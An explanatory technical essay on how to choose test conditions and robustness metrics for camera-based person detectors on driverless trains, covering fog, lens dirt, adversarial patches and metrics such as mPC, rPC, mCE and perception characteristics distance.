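Suppose the standard detector keeps 60% of its accuracy in rain. Training on rain raises this to 80%, and training on fog raises it to 74%. In rain, fog training therefore gives 14 of the 20 percentage points that rain training gives, a ratio of 0.7. If, in fog, rain training gives half the benefit of fog training, the overlap between rain and fog is the average of 0.7 and 0.5, which is 0.6.

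The developer then sets an overlap threshold. The algorithm keeps the corruption that overlaps with the most others at or above this threshold and removes those others. It repeats this until no remaining pair reaches the threshold. If two corruptions tie, it keeps the one with the higher average overlap.

Hsiang and Chen applied this to nine corruptions in simulated city and highway driving. With a threshold of 0.4, three remained in both settings: fog, which also represented rain; defects of 2 × 2 pixels, which also represented five other kinds of pixel defect; and raindrops on the windscreen. They then compared a detector trained on clean images and these three corruptions with one trained on all nine. The scores below are average precision (AP) on a test set with all nine corruptions. AP summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds.

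| Training set | Images | Training time | AP, city | AP, highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine corruptions | 238,080 | 73 hours | 75.1 | 88.6 |
| Three corruptions | 15,360 | 4.7 hours | 75.8 | 89.4 |

The smaller set was thus slightly better at a sixteenth of the size. Filtering accounts for only part of this reduction, because the smaller set also used only one range of intensities for each corruption. Filtering also worked for testing. In the city, a test set with only the three corruptions gave the second detector a score of 75.2 instead of 75.8.

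It is less clear whether fog can represent rain outside this simulator. Hsiang and Chen found that simulated rain alone hardly changed the image, so they also reduced visibility. For rain of 43 millimetres per hour, they set visibility to about 300 metres, although the formula they print gives about 1.1 kilometres. Their simulated rain therefore includes a good deal of fog, which probably accounts for some of the overlap between the two disturbances.

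The overlaps also depend on the scene. The overlap between raindrops and defective pixel columns was 0.38 on the highway and zero in the city, so a railway developer would have to measure the overlaps again on railway images.

A more serious problem is that the score measures how much training helps, not the harm that a safety test is meant to assess. The same training can improve detection under two corruptions even if they cause the detector to miss different things. Before dropping rain from the test, the developer should check that rain and fog make the detector miss the same kinds of people at the same distances. This matters less when choosing training images, because a later test can still reveal any difference.

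The choice of intensity raises a similar difficulty. Hsiang and Chen trained mostly on the range in which a detector's score fell most steeply.

| Simulated condition | AP, city | AP, highway |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78 | 93 |
| Fog, visibility 200 m | 76 | 88 |
| Fog, visibility 50 m | 44 | 59 |
| Fog, visibility 20 m | 7 | 39 |
| Raindrops, rain of 50 mm/h | 61 | 81 |
| 2 × 2 pixel defects over 15% of the image | 56 | 74 |

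For pixel defects, the steepest fall came when between 13% and 15% of the image was defective. A camera with about one in seven pixels broken would fail any reasonable self-check, so this range does not meet the condition that a relevant perturbation must be able to occur.

Far fewer defects could still matter if they are in the wrong place, which the percentage of damaged pixels does not measure. *SynRailObs* (Guo and Rambach, 2025) describes a railway test in which obstacles 70 metres away were less than 20 pixels in size. With the same camera, they would be less than 4 pixels at 386 metres, and a single 4 × 4 defect could cover one completely. A developer would use a longer lens for that distance, but dirt on the windscreen covers more pixels than a sensor defect does. On straight track, the far end of the line stays at almost the same point in the image, so a spot there hides it in frame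 after frame.

### Conditions that occur together

A rain shower reduces visibility, darkens the sky, wets the rails and leaves drops on the windscreen, all at once. Testing each effect alone could miss the combination that the train will meet.

Hsiang and Chen tested pairs of their three remaining corruptions. In the city, the detector trained on single corruptions scored 75.2 on single corruptions and 54.7 on pairs. A detector trained on pairs scored 59.7 on pairs. The drop from 75.2 to 54.7 overstates the effect of combining corruptions, because the pairs included only intensities from the most damaging ranges, such as fog with a visibility of 27.5 or 42.5 metres, while the single-corruption test also included mild ones.

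In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. They varied cloud, rain, fog, and the height and direction of the sun at three levels each, and combined these with four degrees of occlusion, giving 972 scenarios. They used five neural networks to detect the sign. An approach counted as safe if the networks' average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and did not fall below that level afterwards.

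Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun impaired perception the most. In several of the published examples, however, a parked ambulance that partly hid the sign had a larger effect than the weather.

| Scenario | Distance at which confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Ambulance, clear day | 13.55 m |
| Ambulance, heavy rain at night | about 12.55 m |
| Ambulance, cloud, rain and fog at night | about 11 to 12 m |

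The ambulance alone delayed detection until long after the car should have braked. The weather reduced the detection distance by only another metre or two. For the train, this suggests testing the detection of partly hidden people in clear weather before adding other disturbances.

Vassilev and colleagues say they could not include more factors or finer steps because they tested every combination. Six conditions at three levels each (none, moderate and strong) give 729 combinations. Testing only pairs of conditions, each moderate or strong, takes 60. The ODD can reduce this further, since dense fog and a low sun in the lens seldom occur together. It can also help identify larger combinations that do occur together, such as the four effects of a shower.

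### Whether deliberate attacks belong on the list

Adversarial perturbations are the disturbances whose relevance is hardest to judge. Schnitzer and colleagues left them out for the train, while Pavlitska and colleagues rate them as a high risk for cars.

The argument for leaving them out has three premises, although the second is unstated:

1. The risk analysis for the train found it negligibly likely that anyone would create an adversarial perturbation to take over the system's behaviour.
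2. If something almost never happens, it adds almost nothing to the risk, however bad the outcome would be.
3. Researchers still dispute whether testing and training against such perturbations is of any use.

Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the evidence only has to cover natural variations of the image.

Pavlitska and colleagues combine the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. Their argument runs as follows:

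1. Researchers have already used printed patches to fool several kinds of perception system for automated driving.
2. A successful attack could cause a crash, so its impact is high.
3. The attacker has to get close to the vehicle or the scene, which makes an attack moderately feasible.
4. High impact and medium feasibility together make a high risk.

They conclude that the developer should reduce the risk, for example by training the network on such attacks or detecting them during operation. (They also give a high rating to an attacker who manipulates the training images, but that changes the network and not the camera image.)

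The two arguments hardly contradict each other, because one relies on how likely an attack is and the other on how feasible it is. There are good reasons to prefer feasibility. Attacks, unlike fog, may become more frequent when a detector handles them badly. Once somebody publishes a pattern that works, others can copy it and use it on every train with the same software. The absence of attacks on driverless regional trains is also little evidence that attacks are unlikely, because hardly any such trains are running.

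However, if feasibility were the only criterion, almost any disturbance would count as relevant. For example, people can drop concrete blocks from bridges, but few do. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are their own judgement and aren't based on incident data or a wider group of experts. Schnitzer and colleagues report the conclusion of the train's risk analysis but not the reasoning behind it. Readers therefore can't check either estimate.

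The premise about disputed benefits is the weakest of the seven, because it doesn't show that attacks are irrelevant. If testing against attacks is useless, that is a reason to protect the train in some other way, such as with a second type of sensor.

An attacker's pattern is a relevant disturbance if the attacker can put it where it makes the detector fail before the braking point, and if this is easier than causing the same harm by other means. For a car in a city, the first condition is probably met, because anyone can walk up to a sign or a parked vehicle, and the camera passes within a few metres of it.

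The train is different because it has to detect obstacles from hundreds of metres away. At that distance, a sticker on an obstacle fills so few pixels that the camera would hardly register its pattern. A film on the windscreen would work at any distance, but the attacker would need access to the train. Somebody who wanted to hide a concrete block on the track could also throw a grey tarpaulin over it, without knowing anything about neural networks. Leaving out adversarial perturbations is reasonable if the depot is secure and a laser scanner checks the track independently, but harder to justify if trains stand overnight at an open station. A tram that shares the street with cars is closer to the case that Pavlitska and colleagues describe.

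Vandalism is relevant in either case. People who spray-paint trains may cover the camera's window without thinking about the detector. Vassilev and colleagues also tested a stop sign with altered colours, contrast and texture in clear weather. The average confidence fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car came closer and was only about 0.40 at the stopping distance, which ordinary weather tests would not have revealed.

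### Looking for what is missing

Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show a list of conditions is complete, so they also require a search for unknown conditions that degrade performance, which they call counterfactual analysis. One way to do this is to take an image in which the detector finds a person, alter it in small steps and record which changes make the detector miss the person. For example, if the detector fails when the ballast turns slightly redder, the developer has found a condition that people would be unlikely to list.

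Driving until every condition has turned up isn't practical. According to *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), evaluating the safety of automated cars in ordinary traffic would take hundreds of millions of miles. A common shortcut is importance sampling, in which the tester simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur in real traffic and corrects for this in the calculation. In complex scenes, the results can vary so much from one sample to the next that the method becomes very inefficient. Many approaches therefore handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

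Disagreement between several networks can point to difficult images before anyone has labelled them. Vassilev and colleagues measured this disagreement in their simulations and on two real drives past a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 10 mph, the average confidence suddenly dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign, and the networks disagreed strongly. At 25 mph, all five networks failed to find the sign until the car was within its stopping distance, so they agreed almost perfectly. A search based on disagreement would have found the first problem but missed the second, which was more dangerous.

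Trains run on the same lines every day, so the operator knows where every mast and signal stands and can also record whether the detector still finds them. A sudden drop in detections on a day with apparently normal weather would point to a condition that isn't on the list. Masts are much larger than people, however, so a detector could pass this check and still miss someone on the track.

A developer can also estimate how much the list leaves out. Suppose engineers randomly pick 300 detection failures from trial runs with a driver on board and trace each to its cause. If every cause is on the list, they can be 95% confident that unlisted causes account for no more than about 1% of such failures. This estimate applies only to the trial runs and is no longer valid once the train moves to a new route or the developer retrains the network.

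### Whether simulated fog can stand for real fog

Most tests of these conditions use simulated disturbances because real fog can't be produced on demand. Fog simulation usually starts with a clear image and mixes each pixel with the colour of the fog. The share of the original colour that remains follows the same formula as contrast, $0.05^{\,d/V}$, so the software needs the distance to the object shown in each pixel. Simple simulations assume that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that daylight comes evenly from all sides. Real fog varies in density, and at night it scatters light from the train's own headlights back into the camera.

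Vassilev and colleagues say that their simulator, CARLA, simplifies weather considerably and doesn't reproduce camera motion blur. They nevertheless conclude that their two real drives confirm the simulated findings. The drives do show that partial occlusion can delay detection on a real road, but neither took place in fog, so they provide no evidence about its effects.

Better evidence comes from detectors that Hsiang and Chen trained on simulated corruptions and tested on DAWN, a collection of real photographs of traffic in bad weather. Training on the three corruptions raised the score by about 7 points on simulated test images, but by only 1.6 to 3.9 points, depending on the version of the detector, on 491 real images with fog, haze, mist or rainstorms. The training therefore helped in real weather, but perhaps half as much as in the simulated test. The comparison is rough because the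 two sets of images show different scenes. Hsiang and Chen describe a second dataset, Foggy Cityscapes, as real, but it consists of real street scenes with computer-generated fog, so it can't show whether the training helps in real fog.

For railways, Guo and Rambach trained detectors on images made by pasting people, rocks, animals and vehicles onto frames from train videos. They tested the detectors at a site in Chengdu with real track and machines that produce rain and smog. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, the average of AP over all object types.

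| Condition at the site | RE-DETR | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5-s | NanoDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 63.7 | 59.1 | 58.7 | 59.2 |
| Rain | 53.9 | 49.7 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| Fog | 46.8 | 40.9 | 38.9 | 36.1 |
| Dark | 34.1 | 29.1 | 31.8 | 30.7 |

Guo and Rambach attribute the poor results in fog and darkness to a shortage of such images in training. The backgrounds they list were sunny, rainy or snowy, so the experiment shows what happens when a condition is missing from the training images. It doesn't compare simulated fog with real fog. The site is only 80 metres long. In fog with a visibility of 200 metres, an object 80 metres away keeps 30% of its contrast, so detecting it is much easier than finding a person at the train's stopping distance.

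A direct comparison would need the same scene in simulated and in real fog. Schnitzer and colleagues propose two checks for synthetic images in general. The first is whether the detector performs about equally well on real and synthetic images. They consider this insufficient because the result depends heavily on which images the tester compares. The second checks whether the network processes both kinds of image similarly, by recording how strongly its artificial neurons respond to each. If the responses differ by more than a set amount, the synthetic images are suspect. The case study describes both checks but gives no results for them.

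Suitable real images are scarce. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) describes public railway datasets as limited in size and in how well they represent real operation. RailGoerl24, which contains 12,205 images of staged dangerous scenes with people and bicycles, comes from a single location. RAIL-BENCH's own collection for detecting objects and rails has 2,500 images from varied places and weather, with 8,785 marked people. Few of these people are likely to be on the track in fog, and a tester would also need to know how dense the fog was.

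Until such images exist, a poor result in simulated fog is a good reason to improve the detector or restrict the ODD, but a good result is weak evidence that the train can run in real fog. Dirt and water are easier to test because the developer doesn't need to simulate them. Hsiang and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which researchers wetted a pane of glass, held it 3 to 5 centimetres in front of a camera and photographed each scene with and without it. They object that the method only works for still scenes and gives no precise control over the drops. Neither objection matters much for a dummy lying on a test track, and the developer could also apply brake dust or insects from a train in service to the pane.

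## What the different robustness metrics measure

A test under several corruptions produces one result for each corruption at each intensity. Most robustness metrics combine these results into a single number, and the choice of metric can determine which detector ranks first. The table below compares the recall of the detector from the first example (A) with that of two others. Recall is the share of dummies that a detector found, and all the figures are invented.

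| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 99% | 80% | 99% |
| Dirt on the lens | 97% | 79% | 99% |
| Low sun | 94% | 78% | 99% |
| Fog | 90% | 77% | 84% |
| Average of the three corruptions | 93.7% | 78.0% | 94.0% |
| Average divided by clear-weather recall | 94.6% | 97.5% | 94.9% |
| Worst result | 90% | 77% | 84% |

A different detector ranks first in each of the last three rows. B has the best relative result because it performs about equally poorly in every condition, missing at least a fifth of the dummies in each.

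### Averages over corruptions

The average in the table is the mean performance under corruption (mPC), and the ratio below it is the relative performance under corruption (rPC). Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, introduced both for object detectors:

$$\text{mPC}=\frac{\sum_{c,s}P_{c,s}}{N_c\,N_s}\qquad\qquad \text{rPC}=\frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

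$P_{c,s}$ is the detector's performance under corruption $c$ at intensity $s$. The benchmark had 15 corruptions ($N_c = 15$), each at five intensities ($N_s = 5$). mPC is the expected performance if every corruption and every intensity were equally common. rPC is the share of clean performance that remains.

The benchmark's results include a reversal like the one in the table. RetinaNet kept 50.1% of its clean score and Cascade R-CNN kept 49.7%, but Cascade R-CNN scored higher on both clean images (40.4 against 35.6) and corrupted ones (20.1 against 17.8). Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC and treat rPC as additional information. That is the right priority for safety, because a detector that is no worse in fog than in sunshine is still dangerous if it often misses people on the track in both. rPC is more useful for diagnosis. If it is high and recall is still too low, the developer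 should improve the detector in general before working on fog.

mPC can also mislead. It puts C slightly ahead of A, although C misses 16% of the dummies in fog and A misses 10%. C makes up for this with better results in low sun and with dirt on the lens, which doesn't help anyone standing on the track in fog.

Both metrics build on an older one for image classifiers, the mean corruption error (mCE), from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Some corruptions are harder than others, so mCE divides a model's errors under each corruption by those of a baseline model, AlexNet, a classifier from 2012:

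$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\sum_s E^{\text{model}}_{c,s}}{\sum_s E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}$$

$E$ is the share of images that the model classifies wrongly, so a lower mCE is better, and AlexNet's mCE is 100%. Dividing by AlexNet's error gives less weight to the corruptions on which AlexNet made more errors. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error as 56% for changes in brightness and 82% for fog. One extra percentage point of errors under changed brightness therefore raises mCE about 45% more than one extra point in fog. This ratio depends only on AlexNet's errors, so a hazard analysis would produce the same one only by coincidence.

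The choice of baseline can change the ranking of A and C even if neither of them changes. Suppose the baseline is an old train detector that misses 10% of dummies with dirt on the lens, 20% in low sun and 50% in fog. A then has an mCE of 27% and C has 16%, so C is better. If the old detector instead misses 30%, 30% and 20%, A still has 27%, but C has 29% and is now worse.

A variant, the relative mCE, first subtracts each of the two models' clean error from its error on corrupted images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) already contains this formula. By this measure, robustness declined from AlexNet to ResNet, although ResNet is a much more accurate classifier. The metric has the same weakness as rPC, in that it favors models with low clean accuracy, which have less accuracy to lose.

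Researchers still use these formulas, with newer baselines and datasets. The survey *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) calculates mCE with the road-scene detector DETR3D as the baseline. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) reports average precision (AP) under corruption together with a relative corruption error. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also averages AP over three ranges of distance. For a train, averaging over distance would hide the most important information, since good results close to the train could offset poor ones at the braking distance.

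AP can hide a failure because it depends on how a detector ranks its reports by confidence, while a train in service uses one fixed confidence threshold. If fog lowers the confidence of every report by the same amount, AP stays the same, but correct reports may drop below the threshold and the train won't brake. A railway tester should therefore follow *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a small benchmark for search-and-rescue drones, which sets the threshold once on clean images and keeps it for all corrupted ones.

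An average over intensity levels 1 to 5 also depends on how programmers set those levels, which they did for other purposes. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) combines 59 simulated disturbances, each with five intensity levels, from three existing collections and measures how much each level changes an image. Two of the collections contain a "Gaussian blur", but the same level number stands for a different amount of blur in each. Even within one collection, the steps between levels are uneven.

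Measuring the change in the image only partly solves this problem. Becker and colleagues don't claim that their measurements predict how difficult an image is for a detector, and *AegisBench* suggests that they may not. Its simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast almost equally at the highest intensity, but one detector found 39% of people in the smoke and 6% in the dust. For the train, the tester can state intensity in physical units, such as a visibility of 400 metres, and report recall at each level.

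### The worst result over conditions

The simplest worst-case metric is the minimum over all tested conditions in the operational design domain (ODD):

$$P_{\text{worst}}=\min_{c,s}P_{c,s}$$

The worst-case score shows whether the detector performs dangerously badly in any of the conditions it must handle. An average can hide such a condition, because one result of zero among 27 lowers the average by less than four percentage points. On one of the two datasets in *AegisBench*, three detectors lost at most 11% of their recall in simulated rain but all of it in the lowest light.

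The minimum depends on which conditions the tester includes. If the test includes fog so dense that no camera could work, every detector scores zero and the minimum can't be used to compare them. If the tester leaves out smoke, the minimum doesn't reflect performance in smoke. Chance also affects a minimum more than an average. If a detector finds 95% of dummies in each of 20 conditions, and the tester uses 50 dummies per condition, the worst of the 20 results will be 88% or lower more often than not.

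*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) compares a worst-case measure with mPC and rPC on the same models. Its benchmark, MuViS-C, tests virtual sensors, which are models that estimate a quantity from other measurements, such as a tyre's temperature from the driver's inputs and the state of the vehicle. The benchmark doesn't use cameras. It covers nine datasets and ten kinds of sensor failure, including constant offsets, noise, drift and stuck readings. The researchers applied each failure to one input at a time, at 20 intensities from 5% to 100%.

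Performance here is an error, so lower values of mPC and rPC are better, and an rPC of 1 means that the failures had no effect on average. For the worst case, the researchers recorded the lowest intensity at which any failure of any input made the model no better than a constant guess:

$$s_{\text{cross}}=\min_{d,\,c}\ \min\{\,s : \text{error}_{d,c,s}\ge \text{error}_{\text{constant guess}}\,\}$$

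Here $d$ is the kind of failure and $c$ is the affected input. The later a model reaches this point, the better. The results for the six standard models were as follows.

| Model | mPC (1 = best model on every dataset) | rPC | Average rank on the worst case, among nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1.16 | 1.39 | 4.9 |
| XGBoost | 1.20 | 1.28 | 5.6 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 1.21 | 1.53 | 3.5 |
| ModernTCN | 1.40 | 2.11 | 5.9 |
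| TST | 1.48 | 1.72 | 6.2 |
| PatchTSMixer | 1.71 | 1.40 | 6.2 |

Lower is better in every column, and a different model is best in each, as in the invented example. The order of ModernTCN and PatchTSMixer also depends on the metric. ModernTCN had the worst rPC because it was the most accurate model without failures, but its estimates under failures were still better than PatchTSMixer's.

The other three of the nine models were versions of TST trained to withstand failures. One of them shows how misleading rPC can be. For estimating heart rate, this training improved rPC from 1.82 to 1.18, but the average error under failures (mPC) rose from 12.5 to 15.4 beats per minute. rPC improved because the error without failures, which is mPC divided by rPC, almost doubled from about 7 to about 13 beats per minute.

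For tyre temperature, XGBoost had the lowest average error of all nine models. But the worst-case measure showed that it was no better than a constant guess under at least one failure at 5% intensity, the lowest tested.

However, 5% means different things for different failures. An offset at 5% shifts a reading by 0.15 standard deviations, while a sensor stuck at 5% has stopped measuring and reports a value close to its average. A low $s_{\text{cross}}$ may therefore mean that the model needs one of its inputs to work, rather than that it is sensitive to slight faults. The differences between the models' worst-case ranks could also be due to chance (p = 0.19).

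### The smallest perturbation that changes the output

Another family of metrics measures how far an input is from the point at which the model changes its answer:

$$\delta_{\min}(x)=\min\{\,\lVert\delta\rVert : f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\,\}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f$ is the model and $\delta$ is the change to the image. The size of the change, $\lVert\delta\rVert$, is often defined as the largest change to any single pixel. Testers usually use an attack algorithm to search for the smallest change that alters the output. The algorithm modifies the image step by step until the output changes. It may miss a smaller change that would also work, so its result can make the model look more robust than it is.

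The metric is useful for assessing how easily an attacker could alter an image without anyone noticing, but not for assessing the effects of weather. Consider a scale of pixel values from 0 (black) to 255 (white), on which the fog has a value of 200. If visibility is 1 kilometre, fog raises the value of a black coat at a distance of 386 metres from 0 to about 137. An attack, by contrast, may need to change each pixel by only a few levels. A detector could be easy to attack but reliable in fog, or the reverse.

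McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* that the smallest perturbation that causes an error gives no information about how a detector performs under larger ones. As the perturbation grows, one detector may lose a few percentage points of recall and another may fail completely. If their first errors appear at the same intensity, the metric gives them the same score.

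A modified version is more useful for the train. Instead of any change in the output, it looks for the lowest intensity at which performance falls below a required level $\tau$:

$$D_\tau=\inf\{\,\delta : a(\delta)<\tau\,\}$$

Here $a(\delta)$ is the performance at intensity $\delta$. If recall is high enough down to a visibility of 700 metres but not at 600, the operator can let the train run at full speed when visibility is at least 700 metres. The tester has to check several intermediate visibilities, because recall doesn't always fall smoothly as visibility drops.

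Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, turn the question round for networks that assign a class to every pixel, such as the component that marks the track. They set a maximum size $\Delta$ for the perturbation and look for the worst damage that it can do:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\Delta}\ \frac{\text{number of correct pixels that become wrong}}{\text{number of correct pixels}}$$

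According to the paper, the share of wrong pixels is a poor measure of danger. Five wrong pixels scattered across the sky are harmless, but five next to each other in the vehicle's path may hide an obstacle. In the paper's example, one pixel covers about 0.9 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres. With the same camera, it would cover about 7 centimetres at the train's braking distance. A person lying on the track, perhaps 30 centimetres high, would then be only four pixels high.

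Cheng and colleagues therefore move a square window across the image and check whether too many pixels inside it are wrong. The window has to vary in size. In one of their examples, at most 25% of the pixels in any 2 × 2 window are wrong, but four of the nine pixels (44%) in a 3 × 3 window are, so with a limit of 40% the image passes with the smaller window and fails with the larger one.

### The probability of failure under random perturbations

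Risk analysis needs a probability, and none of the metrics so far provides one. If $q(\delta)$ is the chance that the detector fails under disturbance $\delta$, and $p(\delta)$ describes how often each disturbance occurs, the overall probability of failure is

$$P(\text{failure})=\int q(\delta)\,p(\delta)\,d\delta$$

A tester estimates the probability of failure by drawing disturbances at random from $p(\delta)$ and counting the failures. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) recommend random corruptions for assessing the safety of machinery, because the law requires a risk assessment and risk includes the probability of a failure. They regard adversarial perturbations mainly as a security issue.

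The result depends heavily on $p(\delta)$. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people when visibility is above 1 kilometre and 20% when it is between 400 metres and 1 kilometre. A tester who knows nothing about the local weather might draw visibilities uniformly between 400 metres and 10 kilometres. Only 6% of the draws would then be below 1 kilometre, and the probability of failure would be 2.2%. Another tester might draw fog density uniformly over the corresponding range. Density is proportional to 1 divided by visibility, so 62.5% of these draws would give visibilities below 1 kilometre, and the probability of failure would be 12.9%.

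The result equals the probability of failure on demand (PFD) only if $p(\delta)$ describes the disturbances present when a person is on the track, and if a failure means failing to detect that person in time to brake.

Siedel and colleagues don't use observed disturbances in their own metric, minimal separation corruption robustness (MSCR). They add random noise up to half the smallest distance between any two examples of different classes. At this level, a classifier could in principle still get every example right, so any loss is avoidable. They then calculate

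$$\text{MSCR}=\frac{\text{accuracy with noise}-\text{accuracy without noise}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}$$

MSCR equals rPC minus 1, so it can also rank a model with low but steady accuracy above a more accurate one. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the method allows noise of up to 27 brightness levels per pixel. That limit comes from the two most similar pictures in different classes and isn't based on any camera. MSCR can help compare ways of training a classifier, but it doesn't estimate a risk.

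McCoppin and colleagues average performance over perturbations too, but count any performance below the required level $\tau$ as zero. Their metric, expected viable performance (EVP), is the area under the performance curve up to the point where it drops below $\tau$:

$$\text{EVP}=\int_0^{D_\tau}a(\delta)\,d\delta$$

In a test on CIFAR-10 with $\tau$ at 70%, a network trained against small attacks scored better than networks trained against larger attacks. The networks trained against larger attacks lost some accuracy against small attacks, and gained accuracy only where it remained below 70%.

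Ignoring results below $\tau$ is reasonable if the train stops running automatically in such conditions. But if the train can enter a fog bank before anyone notices, EVP leaves out an important difference, because it gives a detector that still finds 69% of people there no more credit than one that finds nobody.

### The distance at which detection becomes reliable

Recall over a set of images doesn't show how far away the detected people were. A detector that finds everyone within 300 metres and nobody beyond could have high recall on a test set with mostly nearby people, but a train that needs 386 metres to stop couldn't use it to stop before reaching someone on the track.

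Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, propose a metric in metres. For each frame $i$, taken at distance $x_i$ from the object, they multiply the detector's confidence by the intersection over union (IoU) of its box with the true one. The result $y_i$ is high only if the detector is confident and the box fits well. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is then

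$$\text{PCD}=\max\{\,x_i : P(y_i>y_{\text{thres}})>p_{\text{thres}}\,\}$$

The perception characteristics distance (PCD) is the greatest distance at which a frame has more than a chosen probability of reaching a chosen score. To estimate that probability, Jiang and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the scores over distance, divide the distances into sections with similar scatter, and assume a normal distribution around the curve. The average PCD (aPCD) combines the results over many values of the probability and score thresholds.

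They tested the metric on a road in Virginia where towers produce artificial rain. They drove a test car towards a red car and a pedestrian dummy and took 1,231 images at distances between 4 and 250 metres, in clear daylight, in daytime rain, and in rain at night with and without streetlights. One part of the paper gives the rainfall as 64 millimetres per hour and another gives it as 20 and 40, so other testers can't easily match the results to a particular intensity of rain.

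In most of the 16 experiments, the same model scored best on aPCD and on the usual metrics. When detecting the car on a rainy night, however, the detector GLIP had a higher aPCD than DyHead (37 metres against 22) but a lower AP (0.29 against 0.36, with a required IoU of 0.5). GLIP's scores were steadier and generally higher over distance. Its aPCD for the pedestrian dummy was higher in daytime rain (35 metres) than in clear daylight (27 metres). Rain is unlikely to help a camera, so other differences between the runs probably affected the result.

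For the train, the tester should redefine PCD as the greatest distance up to which detection is reliable without gaps. This is safer than the current definition, which takes the greatest distance that passes and ignores gaps closer to the train. For example, a detector that is reliable up to 250 metres and again between 400 and 450 metres currently has a PCD of 450 metres. The gap may not matter if the train starts braking at 450 metres and keeps braking, but it does matter on a curve where a person comes into view at 390 metres.

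Jiang and colleagues suggest low values for both thresholds, around 0.1 to 0.3, for emergency braking, because early detection matters more there than precision. A low score threshold is sensible because even a badly fitting box can be a reason to brake. But lowering $p_{\text{thres}}$ increases the reported distance without any change in the detector, and at 0.3 the detector may fail in most frames at that distance. To support a safety claim, the tester should choose a high $p_{\text{thres}}$ or measure how often the whole system reports a person before the braking point. Comparing aPCD with a braking distance makes little sense, because aPCD combines results from strict and lenient thresholds.

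PCD doesn't measure false alarms. In the experiments, every image contained an object, and each model returned only its most confident "car" or "person" prediction.

### Changes inside the network and changed decisions

Some robustness tests measure how far a disturbance moves the network's internal representation of an image, without using the output. This representation is the list of numbers that the network calculates before it makes a decision. These tests are convenient because they need no labelled images. A small movement would be good evidence of robustness if it meant that the decision stayed the same.

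Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, tested this with CLIP, a model that represents images and sentences in the same way, so that one can measure how well they match. He compared each road scene with descriptions of hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, and with harmless ones, such as a clear lane ahead. The hazard score is the difference between the best match in each group:

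$$\Lambda(x)=\max_{h\,\in\,\text{hazards}}\text{match}(x,h)-\max_{n\,\in\,\text{harmless}}\text{match}(x,n)$$

A positive score means the model classifies the scene as hazardous. Richards applied seven kinds of corruption at five intensities to 2,000 images from a public collection of driving scenes. For each image, he measured the change in the hazard score and the drift, the distance between the representations before and after the corruption. He also recorded whether the classification changed.

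| Corruption | Correlation between drift and change in score | Verdict changed | Became a hazard | Hazard disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 10.8% | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Lower resolution | 0.62 | 5.9% | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.59 | 16.2% | 2.7% | 13.5% |
| Low light | 0.55 | 15.4% | 3.4% | 12.0% |
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 24.2% | 4.2% | 20.1% |
| Fog | 0.35 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
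| Occlusion | 0.27 | 17.8% | 15.3% | 2.5% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that more drift always went with a larger change in the score. Drift predicted changes in the score fairly well for JPEG compression but poorly for fog and occlusion. Motion blur changed the most verdicts, although other corruptions moved the representation further. Large changes in the score occurred only when there was some drift, so a very small drift is weak evidence that the score has not changed much, but a moderate drift is of little use for predicting the size of the change.

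The last two columns matter more for a hazard analysis. Most of the corruptions mainly caused missed hazards, which on a train could mean hitting someone. Occlusion, which covered between 5% and 60% of the image, mainly caused false hazards, which would make a train brake unnecessarily. Fog caused both errors about equally often. A single rate of changed verdicts would make occlusion (17.8%) and Gaussian blur (16.2%) look similar, although their consequences are very different.

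Richards compared the model's output on each blurred image with its output on the clean image, not with the correct label. If the model wrongly detected a hazard in the clean image but not in the blurred one, Richards counted this as a missed hazard. The percentages therefore measure how stable the output is, not how often it is correct. A railway tester can measure correctness by comparing the output with labelled images and counting misses and false alarms separately. Some metrics also weight each object by its danger.

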